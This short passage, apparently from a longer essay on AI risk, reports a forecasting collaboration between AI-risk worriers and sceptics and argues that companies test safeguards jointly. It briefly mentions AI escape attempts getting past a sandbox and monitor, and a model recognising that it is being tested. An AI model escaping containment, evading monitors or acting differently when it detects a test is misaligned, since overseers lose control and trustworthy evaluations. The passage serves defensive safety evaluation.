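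Forecasts of extinction will be the hardest to test against events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a 2023 project that brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics. Hickman reports that much of their disagreement came from fundamental differences in worldview. No single event in the next few years is likely to settle that disagreement, but shorter-term forecasts can still show which side is repeatedly surprised by how AI develops.

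Finally, companies should test safeguards before relying on them. Utilities relied on emergency cooling for years before anyone tested it on a nuclear core. An AI company can test its safeguards far more cheaply, and it should test them together as well as individually. For instance, it could take the escape attempts that get past its sandbox and measure how many the monitor also misses. This measurement would replace the most influential guess in the worked example, but the company would have to repeat the test for every new model and check whether the model had recognised it as a test.
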